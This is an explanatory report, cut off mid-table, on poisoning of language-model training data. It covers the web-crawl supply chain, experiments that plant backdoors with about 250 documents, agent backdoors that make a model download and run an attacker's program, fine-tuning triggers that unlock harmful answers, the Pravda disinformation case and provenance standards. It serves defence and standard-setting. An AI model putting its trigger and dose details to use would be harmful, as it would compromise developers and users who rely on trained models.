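# Protecting AI training data from poisoning: provenance records, cleansing standards and regulation

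## How training data is gathered and where it can be poisoned

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It acquires its rules through training rather than from a programmer. During training, computers run trillions of words through the model and adjust billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. The data does much of the job that source code does in ordinary software, so anyone who can change the data has some power to change the program.

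Data poisoning means deliberately adding to or altering a model's training data to change how the model behaves. An attacker need not break into the developer's computers, because most of the data starts as ordinary web pages. These pages reach the developer through crawling organisations, dataset publishers and hosting services, many of which serve several developers at once. A developer can filter its own copy of the data, but it cannot secure other people's websites. Anyone who has to protect training data therefore needs to know which protections one developer can provide alone and which need a shared standard, a shared service or a regulator.

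### One page's route into a model

The owner of a bicycle repair site decides what a page on it contains, but the company that hosts the site, the makers of its plugins and visitors who leave comments can change the page too.

Next a crawler copies the page. A crawler is a program that follows links across the web and saves what it finds. Developers can run their own, but a great deal of training text comes from the archives of Common Crawl, a foundation that has released a new crawl every month for the past year. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the pages in that month's archive came from 33.6 million registered domains and included 479 million addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Vetting that many publishers one by one is hardly possible. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away, or block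 them, but otherwise Common Crawl decides what its archives include. Amazon's cloud storage holds the files, and there are some copies on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets.

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, documented the next stage in detail in *Olmo 3* (2025), its account of a family of openly published models. It started with 104 Common Crawl archives and extracted plain text from the pages, reusing text already extracted in a public dataset called DCLM where available. It then reduced the size of the collection.

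| Step in preparing Olmo 3's web text | Documents left |
| --- | --- |
| Common Crawl archives up to the end of 2024 | 252.6 billion |
| Rules on spam, length, symbols and language | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality for the final mix | 3.15 billion |

About one document in eighty got through. When several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the surviving version may not be the original. A small classifier, trained on question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversation logs as examples of good text, then graded each document for quality. These steps target spam, repetition and poor writing, so a fluent page with one false claim could pass them all.

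The developer still has to decide how much of each source to use. The Olmo 3 team trained many tiny models on different blends and used their scores to choose a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Web pages from Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the mix and academic PDFs 13.6%; the rest was computer code, mathematical pages, research papers and Wikipedia. The pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the mix contains 409 billion, so the average piece of code appeared about three times. The mathematical pages appeared more than four times. A bad document in a small collection that the developer values highly would be repeated in the same way.

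Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this mix. Of the steps in this process, the developer fully controls only filtering, mixing and pretraining.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely an outsider who owns no site is to get text into training data through comment sections. It multiplies three probabilities: that a page takes comments, that a planted comment survives conversion to plain text, and that the page then survives filtering. Site owners control the first, whoever runs the crawl and extracts the text controls the second, and the developer fully controls only the third. Of 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive of late 2025, 3.4% had comments. The researchers replaced real comments with test text in their own copies of the pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the test text,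 and 5.5% of what remained passed filters taken from Olmo 3's pipeline.

The product is about 0.13% of crawled pages. By comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's pool. This comparison probably understates the reach of comments, because the first figure is a share of all pages crawled and the second is a share of the documents left after most have been removed. However, 0.13% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the team never posted anything on a live site, and pages that display comments may require a login or have a moderator who deletes junk. Using the same method, the team found that the text of automated advertisements does not appear in the plain text extracted from the crawl, so attackers cannot use those advertisements to poison the data.

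### One supply, many developers

According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Olmo 3's data pool and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other public datasets. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model whose English and Chinese web corpus draws on the same archives up to October 2025. Its training data also includes code, PDFs and large amounts of machine-written text.

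Datasets that look independent often draw on the same earlier collections. The research papers in Olmo 3's training data came from Proof-Pile-2, whose makers had taken them from another dataset, RedPajama. Olmo 3's mathematical pages are a reprocessed slice of Common Crawl, and its code comes from a refined version of an earlier public collection. An error or a planted file in an early collection passes to every dataset built from it, and a developer using one of the later datasets may have had no dealings with the people who made the first copy.

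Developers can depend on sources they have little authority over. For example, they take copies of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and where volunteers reverse bad edits by their own rules and at their own pace.

Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads its own copy of the pages. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, warns that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Integrity checks on the downloaded files can close this gap.

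A developer can reduce its exposure by choosing sources more narrowly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), for example, describes eight terabytes of text limited to public-domain and openly licensed works. However, a licence only establishes who may copy a text and gives no assurance about who has altered it. Running one's own crawler also helps. The Allen Institute gathered its 238 million PDFs with its own program, so it knew where and when it had fetched each file, but not who had written it. For the same reason, the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence-research programme on hidden behaviour in AI models, argues that defenders must examine the entire supply chain, from raw data to working model.

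### Licensed data, human labels, user feedback and machine-written text

Developers get licensed data under contract from a publisher or data broker, which controls the text until delivery. Before then, its staff, its suppliers or an intruder could alter the text. Unlike with data scraped from the open web, the developer has someone to question and hold liable, but records can still go missing. A 2026 Mondaq article on AI and Nigerian law describes organisations scraping, licensing or buying training data, sending it to contractors for labelling, running it through several pipelines and combining it with outside models. Without a reliable history of the data, it may be impossible to tell when a bad sample came in or which models it reached.

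Human labels matter most in fine-tuning, the later training on smaller, chosen data that adapts a model to its job. People write sample answers or choose the better of two replies. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers may deliberately recruit many participants for this work, which gives an attacker more opportunity. Developers have far more control over this data than over web data because they pick the contractor and can check the output. But a dishonest labeller is also better placed to poison the data than a dishonest commenter on the web, because the labeller's work goes straight into the training set without first having to be collected by a crawl.

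The documented real-world cases involve users. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and shut it down after 16 hours because interactions with trolls had led it to post offensive tweets. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted altered variants of one ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service for identifying malicious files, so that it would misclassify the family. Vassilev and colleagues, who collect these incidents, trace the weakness to systems that kept learning from public input after release. Developers can restrict this source of data on their own by not training on user input until someone has reviewed it.

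Text generated by other models is harder to classify. The developer chooses to use it and may produce it in-house, but the text depends on how the generating model was trained and what it read while writing. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) simulated a strong "teacher" model collecting examples of completed tasks to train a smaller model. Hostile instructions planted in the tools and web pages the teacher used led it to include poisoned examples. The smaller model acquired the backdoor but also did better on ordinary tasks than the clean baseline, so a developer looking at the scores would have thought the data was an improvement. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that when model-written text re-enters training with no record of its origin, errors and the remains of attacks can reinforce themselves over time.

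### Poisoning, poor data and tampered models

Old facts, careless labels and unrepresentative samples distort a model even when no one has poisoned its training data. The survey calls these passive contamination and distinguishes them from active poisoning, in which an attacker selects text to cause some later behaviour. The Mondaq article separates the two because they require different investigations, legal analyses and repairs.

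Poisoning differs from contamination in intent, which makes some cases hard to classify. Troll farms publish large volumes of false material for human readers. If a crawler copies it, a model may learn the falsehoods, but this is contamination unless the troll farm meant to influence models. A filter can't detect intent and has to treat both in the same way, but an investigator or a court has to consider intent.

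Model poisoning is a separate attack that alters the model itself, usually its weights, rather than the training data. A developer may download a model that a stranger has modified, or train jointly with partners who each send in updates to the weights, one of which is malicious. Small add-on files called adapters can also change a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Even a perfect record of the training data would reveal none of this, so defenders need separate checks on the model files, such as digital signatures that show who vouched for them. If one company trains a model on poisoned data and publishes it, however, everyone who builds on that model inherits the damage. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through later fine-tuning and safety training.

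### What poisoners try to achieve

Some attackers want to reduce a model's overall accuracy so much that people stop using it. In an early experiment, researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate mail. Attacks like this are usually the easiest to notice because the loss of accuracy shows up in ordinary tests.

Targeted poisoning leaves most of a model's behavior unchanged. Someone with access to a bank's records might label one kind of fraud as legitimate, and a model trained on those records would miss that fraud but still catch the rest. Overall accuracy barely changes, and an investigator who finds the error may mistake it for an unusual case.

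A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal, the trigger, is present. In the standard demonstration, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The resulting classifier worked normally on clean images but gave the attacker's answer whenever the patch appeared. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase, and it could stop the model from refusing harmful requests. Routine testing will miss a backdoor unless the tests happen to include the trigger.

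There is some disagreement about how practical poisoning is. Vassilev and colleagues call it difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process, but they also note that a person of limited means could control a fraction of the public datasets. The second point seems more important for pretraining on web text, because anyone who can publish a page has some of that control. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that training on several trillion tokens does not protect developers, because an attacker does not have to supply a fixed share of them. In its experiments, about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor.

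## How much poison a defence must be able to catch

The writers of a standard for clean training data have to decide how much poison to allow. Even a limit of one poisoned document in a million would allow about 3,000 among the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's final mix. Whether 3,000 is dangerous depends on the smallest amount of poison that does harm, and on whether that amount grows with the dataset.

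Until late 2025, researchers generally assumed that the amount of poison an attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset. They gave the attacker a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which made large datasets look safe because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens that someone has to write and get into a web crawl. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* challenged this assumption. The paper came from researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Oxford University and ETH Zurich.

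### The 250-document experiment

The team trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to be efficient, which came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. To separate the effect of model size from that of dataset size, they also trained the two smallest models on half and on double the usual amount of text. They repeated each of the 24 set-ups three times, for a total of 72 models.

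The backdoor was deliberately crude. The poisoned documents paired its trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, with gibberish so that the model would write nonsense after the trigger. The team chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model obey harmful requests can be measured only after later training has taught the model to refuse them.

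To measure the attack's success, they gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the tag and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable each token is. A rise of 50 meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at the end of training for every model size. A chart in Anthropic's summary of the work shows a rise of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 to 500 for the two largest. The attack also worked at every size with 500 documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100.

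A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. Dividing by the 260 billion tokens that the largest model read gives 0.0000016, or 0.00016%. The same sum for each size gives these shares:

| Model size (parameters) | Tokens of training text | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
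| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack still worked even though the poisoned share fell more than twentyfold from the top row to the bottom. If the pattern held for a dataset as large as Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens, the poisoned share would be about one token in 14 million. This is an extrapolation, since Olmo 3's mix is 23 times larger than the largest dataset in the experiment.

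The team also resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and planted a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. However, poison worked less efficiently when many examples sat in the same batch, the set of data a model processes in one learning step. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. This offers defenders little protection, because poisoned pages in a huge dataset would normally end up in different batches.

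Ordinary tests gave no warning. On eight standard benchmarks, a poisoned Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the clean one.

### Fine-tuning takes fewer examples

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller, and the attacks on them used far fewer poisoned examples. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. They then used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

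The researchers fitted equations to the fine-tuning results and found that the number of poisoned examples needed rises roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The double logarithm grows very slowly, from 1.9 for a thousand examples to 2.4 for a hundred thousand and 3.3 for a trillion. The researchers warn that small changes in the data or in the permitted mathematical operations would yield a different equation, so the curve describes their experiments but is a poor tool for predicting results outside them.

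The threshold also depended on the learning rate, which controls how far a model adjusts itself at each training step. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest rate tested and 90 at the lowest. A standard that fixed a safe number of bad fine-tuning examples would therefore be right for some training runs and wrong for others on the same dataset.

One of the poisoned Llama models was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and obeyed 96% of those with it. It also did better on three question-answering benchmarks than a model the team fine-tuned without poison (75% against 50% on the easiest). The team attributes this to greater variety in the poisoned set, but it tested only 100 questions per benchmark.

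*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect. The evidence is early, because the experiments used small openly available models and mostly harmless traits, such as a liking for owls or the manner of a 19th-century character. The paper also suggests that the effect can arise without an attacker. The dilution result and the near-flat curves above are reasons not to accept dilution as a form of cleansing.

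### What later training removed

Developers do a lot of further training after pretraining, and some of it may remove the effects of poison. In the 250-document study, the team continued pretraining Pythia on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the language-switching backdoor faded slowly. The speed depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they thought three mixtures were too few to support a general rule. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed it with clean examples, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples.

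They also simulated safety training by giving the models German questions with English answers, the opposite of the behaviour they had planted. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models to below 30% but not to zero. On Pythia, 2,000 examples cut it to close to zero.

The last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the corrective examples targeted exactly the planted behaviour. Developers already train models to refuse harmful requests, so their training would similarly target a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. But they have no reason to write corrective examples for a hidden behaviour they have never imagined. Earlier research on whether backdoors survive later training is also mixed. One group found that backdoors that produce gibberish survived, but those for obeying harmful requests mostly didn't. Another found that larger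 models retain backdoors better, though it had planted them by fine-tuning.

The 250-document team claims less than many retellings suggest. They did not demonstrate a complete attack, from planting web pages to making a finished product misbehave. Anthropic adds that it doesn't know whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant than gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise objects that a model trained to produce gibberish on cue is far from one that steals data, and that the largest model in the experiment was far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

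### A more harmful backdoor

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of that objection. The experiments examined whether poison in pretraining data alone could compromise an agent, meaning a model that runs commands on a user's computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the attacker controls. The team trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned them into agents through three stages of training on clean data.

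Their measure of success favours the attacker. They let the agent try each prompt 32 times and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command, reasoning that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times. With 0.1% of the training tokens poisoned, the largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was a kind of file path that appears in users' own requests, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to put where the agent would read it. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and their scores on ordinary tasks matched those of clean models.

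A dose of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, however, or about 240 times as much text as the 250 documents, so the team also tried smaller doses on the largest model. At 0.0005%, which is 2,500 documents and about 500,000 tokens, the success rate fell to 1.4%, even though this was slightly more text than the gibberish backdoor needed to work.

I would not take the 1.4% figure as evidence of a safe level, though, and a regulator shouldn't either. It comes from a single training run, and a dose 20 times larger gave only 0.8%, so chance plays a large part. The low-dose runs also used only the rare-character trigger, which was much weaker than the file-path trigger at the full dose. We still don't know how the file-path trigger behaves at 500,000 tokens.

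At a fixed dose of 0.1%, the file-path backdoor's success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% in larger ones. Every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so this is evidence that bigger models learn more from the same poison, but it doesn't show what happens when the clean data grows with the model. The most effective poison was written as ordinary prose instead of imitating a chat with an assistant, which gives a filter less to look for.

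### False beliefs and general damage

Poison can work without a trigger. In a *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training dataset with false medical claims. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, but did as well as clean models on the benchmarks commonly used for medical models. As a target for a standard, 0.001% is ambiguous because the amount of poison it represents depends on the size of the dataset. It would be 2.6 million tokens in the largest dataset of the 250-document experiment and 59 million in Olmo 3's mix. If the number of false passages matters more than their share, an attacker could poison Olmo 3 with far fewer than 59 million tokens.

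There is some evidence that the number of poisoned tokens does matter for beliefs. Graf and colleagues, whose estimate for web comments appeared earlier, also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and measured how often each model preferred the favoured name. They give doses as percentages, but each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so one can calculate the number of poisoned tokens. The smallest model with 0.01% poison and the 709-million-parameter model with 0.001% were both trained on between 260,000 and 290,000 poisoned tokens. Although the shares differed tenfold, the models' preferences shifted by similar amounts, 9.5 and 11.1 percentage points.

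Most of the shift disappeared after the models were trained on clean data to answer requests, a step called instruction tuning. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. At a dose of 0.001%, the largest model was 11.2 points above its unpoisoned counterpart before instruction tuning and 2.3 points above it afterwards.

This trend is the opposite of the one in the agent experiment, in which larger models kept more of the poison. One possible reason is that ordinary web text often discusses Boeing and Airbus and so competes with the poison, whereas the agent's trigger appeared only in the attacker's documents. The two teams also used different model sizes and training recipes, and neither tested this explanation. For now, a standard can't assume that later cleaning is easier or harder for larger models.

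General damage to a model's quality is a separate matter, and here the share of bad data does seem to be the right measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining text, written ε, and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean test data, written Δ. Their results roughly fit a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

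C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training, but both change as training continues and as models grow. The exponent a determines how much a partial clean-up reduces the damage. The paper proves that if everything about the training responds smoothly to the poison, a should be 2, so halving the poison cuts the damage to a quarter, but its trained models gave exponents that were not whole numbers.

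To explain this, they solved a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples reduces the poison's effect but also discards some of that information, and balancing these two effects produces a fractional exponent. Its value depends on q, which describes how rare the extremes are. If the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of things to learn, the exponent is q/(q + 2). If examples are abundant, it is 2 − 2/q.

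If q = 4, for example, the exponents are 0.67 and 1.5. A filter that removes 90% of the poison would then leave about 21% of the damage with an exponent of 0.67 and about 3% with 1.5, compared with 1% for an exponent of 2. These figures come from a simplified model and shouldn't go into a standard, but they show why a filter that catches most bad text may leave more of the damage than its catch rate implies.

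### Turning doses into a target

A standard probably needs a percentage limit for the junk and careless errors that reduce quality, and a limit on the number of documents for deliberate backdoors. The second limit is harder to meet. In the 250-document experiment, 100 documents were too few to create a backdoor, so suppose a developer wants no more than 100 to get through. A filter then has to catch 60% of the poisoned documents if the attacker has placed 250 in the raw data, 90% if the attacker has placed 1,000, and 99% if the attacker has placed 10,000.

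The attacker chooses that starting number, and the developer doesn't know it. Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that filters would need near-perfect recall, meaning they would have to find almost every poisoned document. Random spot checks can't do this, since 250 poisoned documents in Olmo 3's web text would be one in 12.6 million. Fine-tuning data is small enough for people to read, but fewer than 100 poisoned examples can be harmful there.

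A limit that counts only documents would also be easy to get around. Anthropic notes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. It argues that the attacker's main problem is getting chosen text into the dataset, rather than the number of documents. If 0.13% of attempts succeed, as the rough comment-section estimate suggests, 250 surviving documents would require attempts on about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible with automation, although logins and moderators would block some attempts. So a developer gains more from controlling which sources can enter than from setting a finer limit on what may remain. Excluding sources also lowers the number of poisoned documents that the filter has to catch.

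### The Pravda network

The best-known claim of poisoning outside the laboratory concerns Pravda, a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites. The sites collect material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and write nothing original, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). According to an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, they published 3.6 million articles in 2024, aimed at 49 countries. Hardly anyone seems to read them. The Decoder, a technology news site, cites traffic data showing fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of the sites.

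Because the Pravda network published so much for so few readers, the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, suggested in February 2025 that the network was writing for chatbots. The tactic soon became known as "LLM grooming". The next month NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that they repeated the stories in 33% of their responses.

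A chatbot can pick up a false story from its training data, or it can find the story in a web search while answering and repeat it. Only the first is data poisoning, and cleaning the dataset would help only with that. Coverage often blurred the two. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) has training data in its title, but the NewsGuard passage it quotes is about the chatbots' "retrieved data". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* states that the articles enter training data. McKenzie Sadeghi, who co-wrote the audit, has since defined grooming as publishing material so that it becomes part of what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize". That definition covers both routes, and a count of bad answers doesn't show which route produced them.

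*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) offered a different explanation: data voids, which are topics on which reliable sources have published little, so that a search turns up whatever is there. The researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok in four separate sessions from Manchester and four from Bern, which produced 416 answers. Five prompts came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned claims that major news outlets had widely debunked, and five mirrored obscure stories found on Pravda sites.

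Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and four of those used the link to support the false claim. All 34 answered narrow prompts on topics that mainstream news had barely covered. The researchers argue that successful grooming would have shown up across all kinds of prompt. They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, choosing obscure questions designed to evade the chatbots' safeguards, and counting answers that mentioned a false claim only to flag it as false.

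The 33% and 5% results differ partly because the two teams asked different questions. A set containing only stories that Pravda had pushed should produce more bad answers than one that includes famous hoaxes. The teams also tested different groups of chatbots and scored the answers by different rules, so neither percentage measures how often ordinary users meet these claims. An informal re-test published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found no Pravda links. Its author calls it anecdotal, and the chatbots may have changed in the months between tests.

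I find the data-void explanation more convincing for the links, since a link is a sign that the chatbot had searched. It's a weaker argument against grooming, because someone can fill a void on purpose, as Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge, and a propagandist who wanted results would choose thinly covered topics. Lawfare accepts both explanations, attributing some failures to stories that happened to appear in search results and others to deliberate attempts to corrupt the systems. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) likewise describes grooming as an attempt to target voids.

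The study also does not rule out an effect on training. Seventeen of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood did not rely on a Pravda link. The chatbots may have learned those claims in training, found them on other sites or agreed with a leading question. To tell these explanations apart, a tester would have to ask the same questions with web search switched off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

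The 250-document result doesn't settle the matter either. Pravda published 3.6 million articles in one year, so even if only a tiny fraction reached the training data, they would exceed the laboratory threshold. But the laboratory trigger was a tag with no other meaning, whereas a false story about Ukraine has to compete with a lot of other reporting, except on topics that few other sources cover.

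### How often poisoning happens

None of this work measures how often poisoning occurs. The 0.13% figure for web comments would be the same if nobody had ever planted a poisoned comment. NewsGuard and Alyukov's team counted chatbot answers and did not look inside training data. Incidents such as the attack on Gmail's spam filter prove that people try to poison systems, but a handful of known cases doesn't show how often they do.

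Investigators could get part of the way by searching an open dataset such as FineWeb for pages from known propaganda domains and counting those that survived filtering. Chatbot companies would have to run the same search on their private data. Even then the count would be a minimum, because it would include only campaigns already identified. The most effective documents in the agent experiment read like routine technical notes, and no list of suspicious domains would have picked them out. Without a reliable rate, standard-setters can estimate what a given dose of poison would do, but not how many attacks a stricter limit would prevent.

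## Recording where the data came from

A developer can control which sources enter a dataset only if it knows what they are. A provenance record lists where each piece of data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. *PROV-XML* (Moreau, 2013) defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing data, which a reader can use to assess the data's quality, reliability or trustworthiness.

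Moreau's document is part of PROV, a general model for provenance records from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. In PROV, an entity is a thing, such as a web page or a file. An activity, such as a crawl, produces or changes an entity. An agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. For the page on the bicycle repair site, the live page and the saved copy are entities, the crawl that produced the copy is the activity, and Common Crawl is the agent. If every later version links to the one before it, an investigator can trace a training file back to the original page.

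### What to write down, and when

The details of collection are the easiest to lose. For a web page, the record should include the full address, the time of the fetch, the program that made it and a hash of the content received. The page may change the next day, and a later visitor couldn't see what the crawler received. For licensed data, the record should include the supplier and the supplier's own sources. For human labels, it should include a code for each worker and the instructions they followed. For text written by another model, it should include that model's exact version and a list of anything it read while writing. In the *Malice in Agentland* simulation, the poison came from hostile tools and pages that the teacher model used, so a record of only that model's name would not have shown the cause.

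Each transformation needs an entry with the input files, the output files, the program, its version and settings, and the person who ran it. The entry should also list what the step removed. Olmo 3's pipeline, for example, removed near-copies of documents. If a pipeline like this discards the copies' web addresses, an investigator who later finds that a remaining document is poisoned can't tell which site had a clean original or how many other sites had the same text.

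When data changes hands, its provenance record has to go with it, and the recipient should check the files against that record before accepting them. Stanford Law School's *AI Data Stewardship Framework*, a checklist for companies that buy, sell or train on data, notes that licensees usually rely on the supplier's warranty about provenance and legal rights. It recommends admitting only pre-approved sources, meaning those under contractual requirements, and holding suppliers to policies at least as strict as the buyer's own. This suits licensed data, but no developer can sign contracts with the owners of every site in a web crawl.

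Lawyers read a provenance record for permissions, while auditors and courts read it for evidence of reasonable care. Engineers looking for poisoned data need addresses, times and batch numbers, which matter much less to lawyers. Several existing formats grew out of concerns about licensing and compliance, and their fields reflect that.

### The formats in use

The Data & Trust Alliance is a consortium mostly of large companies that use data. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 19 of its members, including American Express, Pfizer and Walmart, drew up version 1.0.0 of its provenance standards, published in July 2024. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the eight areas the standards cover: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy, recency, data type, intended use and restrictions. *Frequently Asked Questions*, an independent developer's guide, lists 22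 fields in the standards, eight of which cover how people may use the data.

OASIS (2025), a standards organisation, announced in March 2025 that a new committee would turn the Alliance's work into a formal technical standard. The committee approved a first draft with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026). The draft is dated 7 May 2026, and comments were due by 12 June (OASIS, *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026). Although the version numbers are similar, the Alliance's 1.0.0 is a finished document, while the fields in OASIS's 1.0 could still change when it went out for comment.

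Datasheets, which Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, are written documents with headings for motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance. No standards body backs them. A person can learn a lot from a good datasheet, but a program can't easily search it, and a team that trains on hundreds of datasets would have to read one for each.

Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets from MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), currently at version 1.1, dated 29 January 2026, uses PROV's vocabulary for provenance. Every record must include a name, description, licence, web address, creator, publication date and list of files. The PROV links are recommended but not required. File hashes are also optional, though the specification strongly recommends them for datasets with version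 numbers. A record can therefore comply with Croissant and contain almost nothing about the dataset's history.

MLCommons (2026) counts 700,000 datasets with Croissant metadata, which the hosting sites Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML all embed. Most of these datasets probably have no PROV links, because MLCommons presents machine-readable provenance as new in Croissant 1.1, and a hosting site can generate a basic record automatically from existing documentation. The announcement lists Common Crawl as an adopter of version 1.1 but later mentions "growing community interest" in applying similar standards to Common Crawl's collections, so it's unclear how much of the crawl the new records cover.

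C2PA content credentials come from a coalition whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A credential is a signed statement, attached to one media file, that lists the signer's identity, the edits made and any source files used. The format suits photographs, audio and video much better than ordinary web text, and many sites strip this information when they process uploads.

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, so that a customer can check for components with known faults. Two of the main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can now list datasets too. SPDX, hosted by the Linux Foundation, added this in version 3.0 in 2024, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added it in version 1.5 in 2023. Both can link a dataset to the models trained on it, which helps in tracing poisoned data.

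| | Data & Trust Alliance 1.0.0 | Datasheet | Croissant 1.1 | C2PA | SPDX 3.0 dataset profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Source and issuer | Description of collection | Link to the source; responsible agent | Signer; source files | Supplier; description of collection |
| Changes | Lineage | Description of processing | Linked activities | Signed list of edits | Description of preprocessing |
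| Dates | Creation and issue | Description of collection | Publication; optional times for activities | Time of signing | Build and release |
| Hash | Not a core field | No set field | Optional | Built in | Optional |
| Permissions | Rights and restrictions | Uses and distribution | Licence, required | Optional | Licence |
| Finest detail | Usually the dataset | The dataset | A single value | One media file | A dataset or file |

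The last row matters most for poisoning. A record for a whole dataset can't separate 250 bad pages from millions of good ones. Croissant can hold an entry for every value in a table, and an example in its specification attaches an annotator's identity to each label on a set of images. A developer who caught one dishonest labeller could then remove all of that person's labels.

### A record for one collection of web text

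Suppose a small developer builds a collection of 10 million pages about repairs, including the one from the bicycle site. The developer describes the dataset and its files in Croissant and adds a row of details for each page. The entries below are invented.

| Field | Example entry | Help in tracing a poisoned batch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name and version | Repair Text 1.2 | Some: shows which release is affected |
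| Licence | Mixed, by page | None |
| Intended use | Pretraining | None |
| Source archive | Common Crawl, June 2026 | High: leads to the raw copy |
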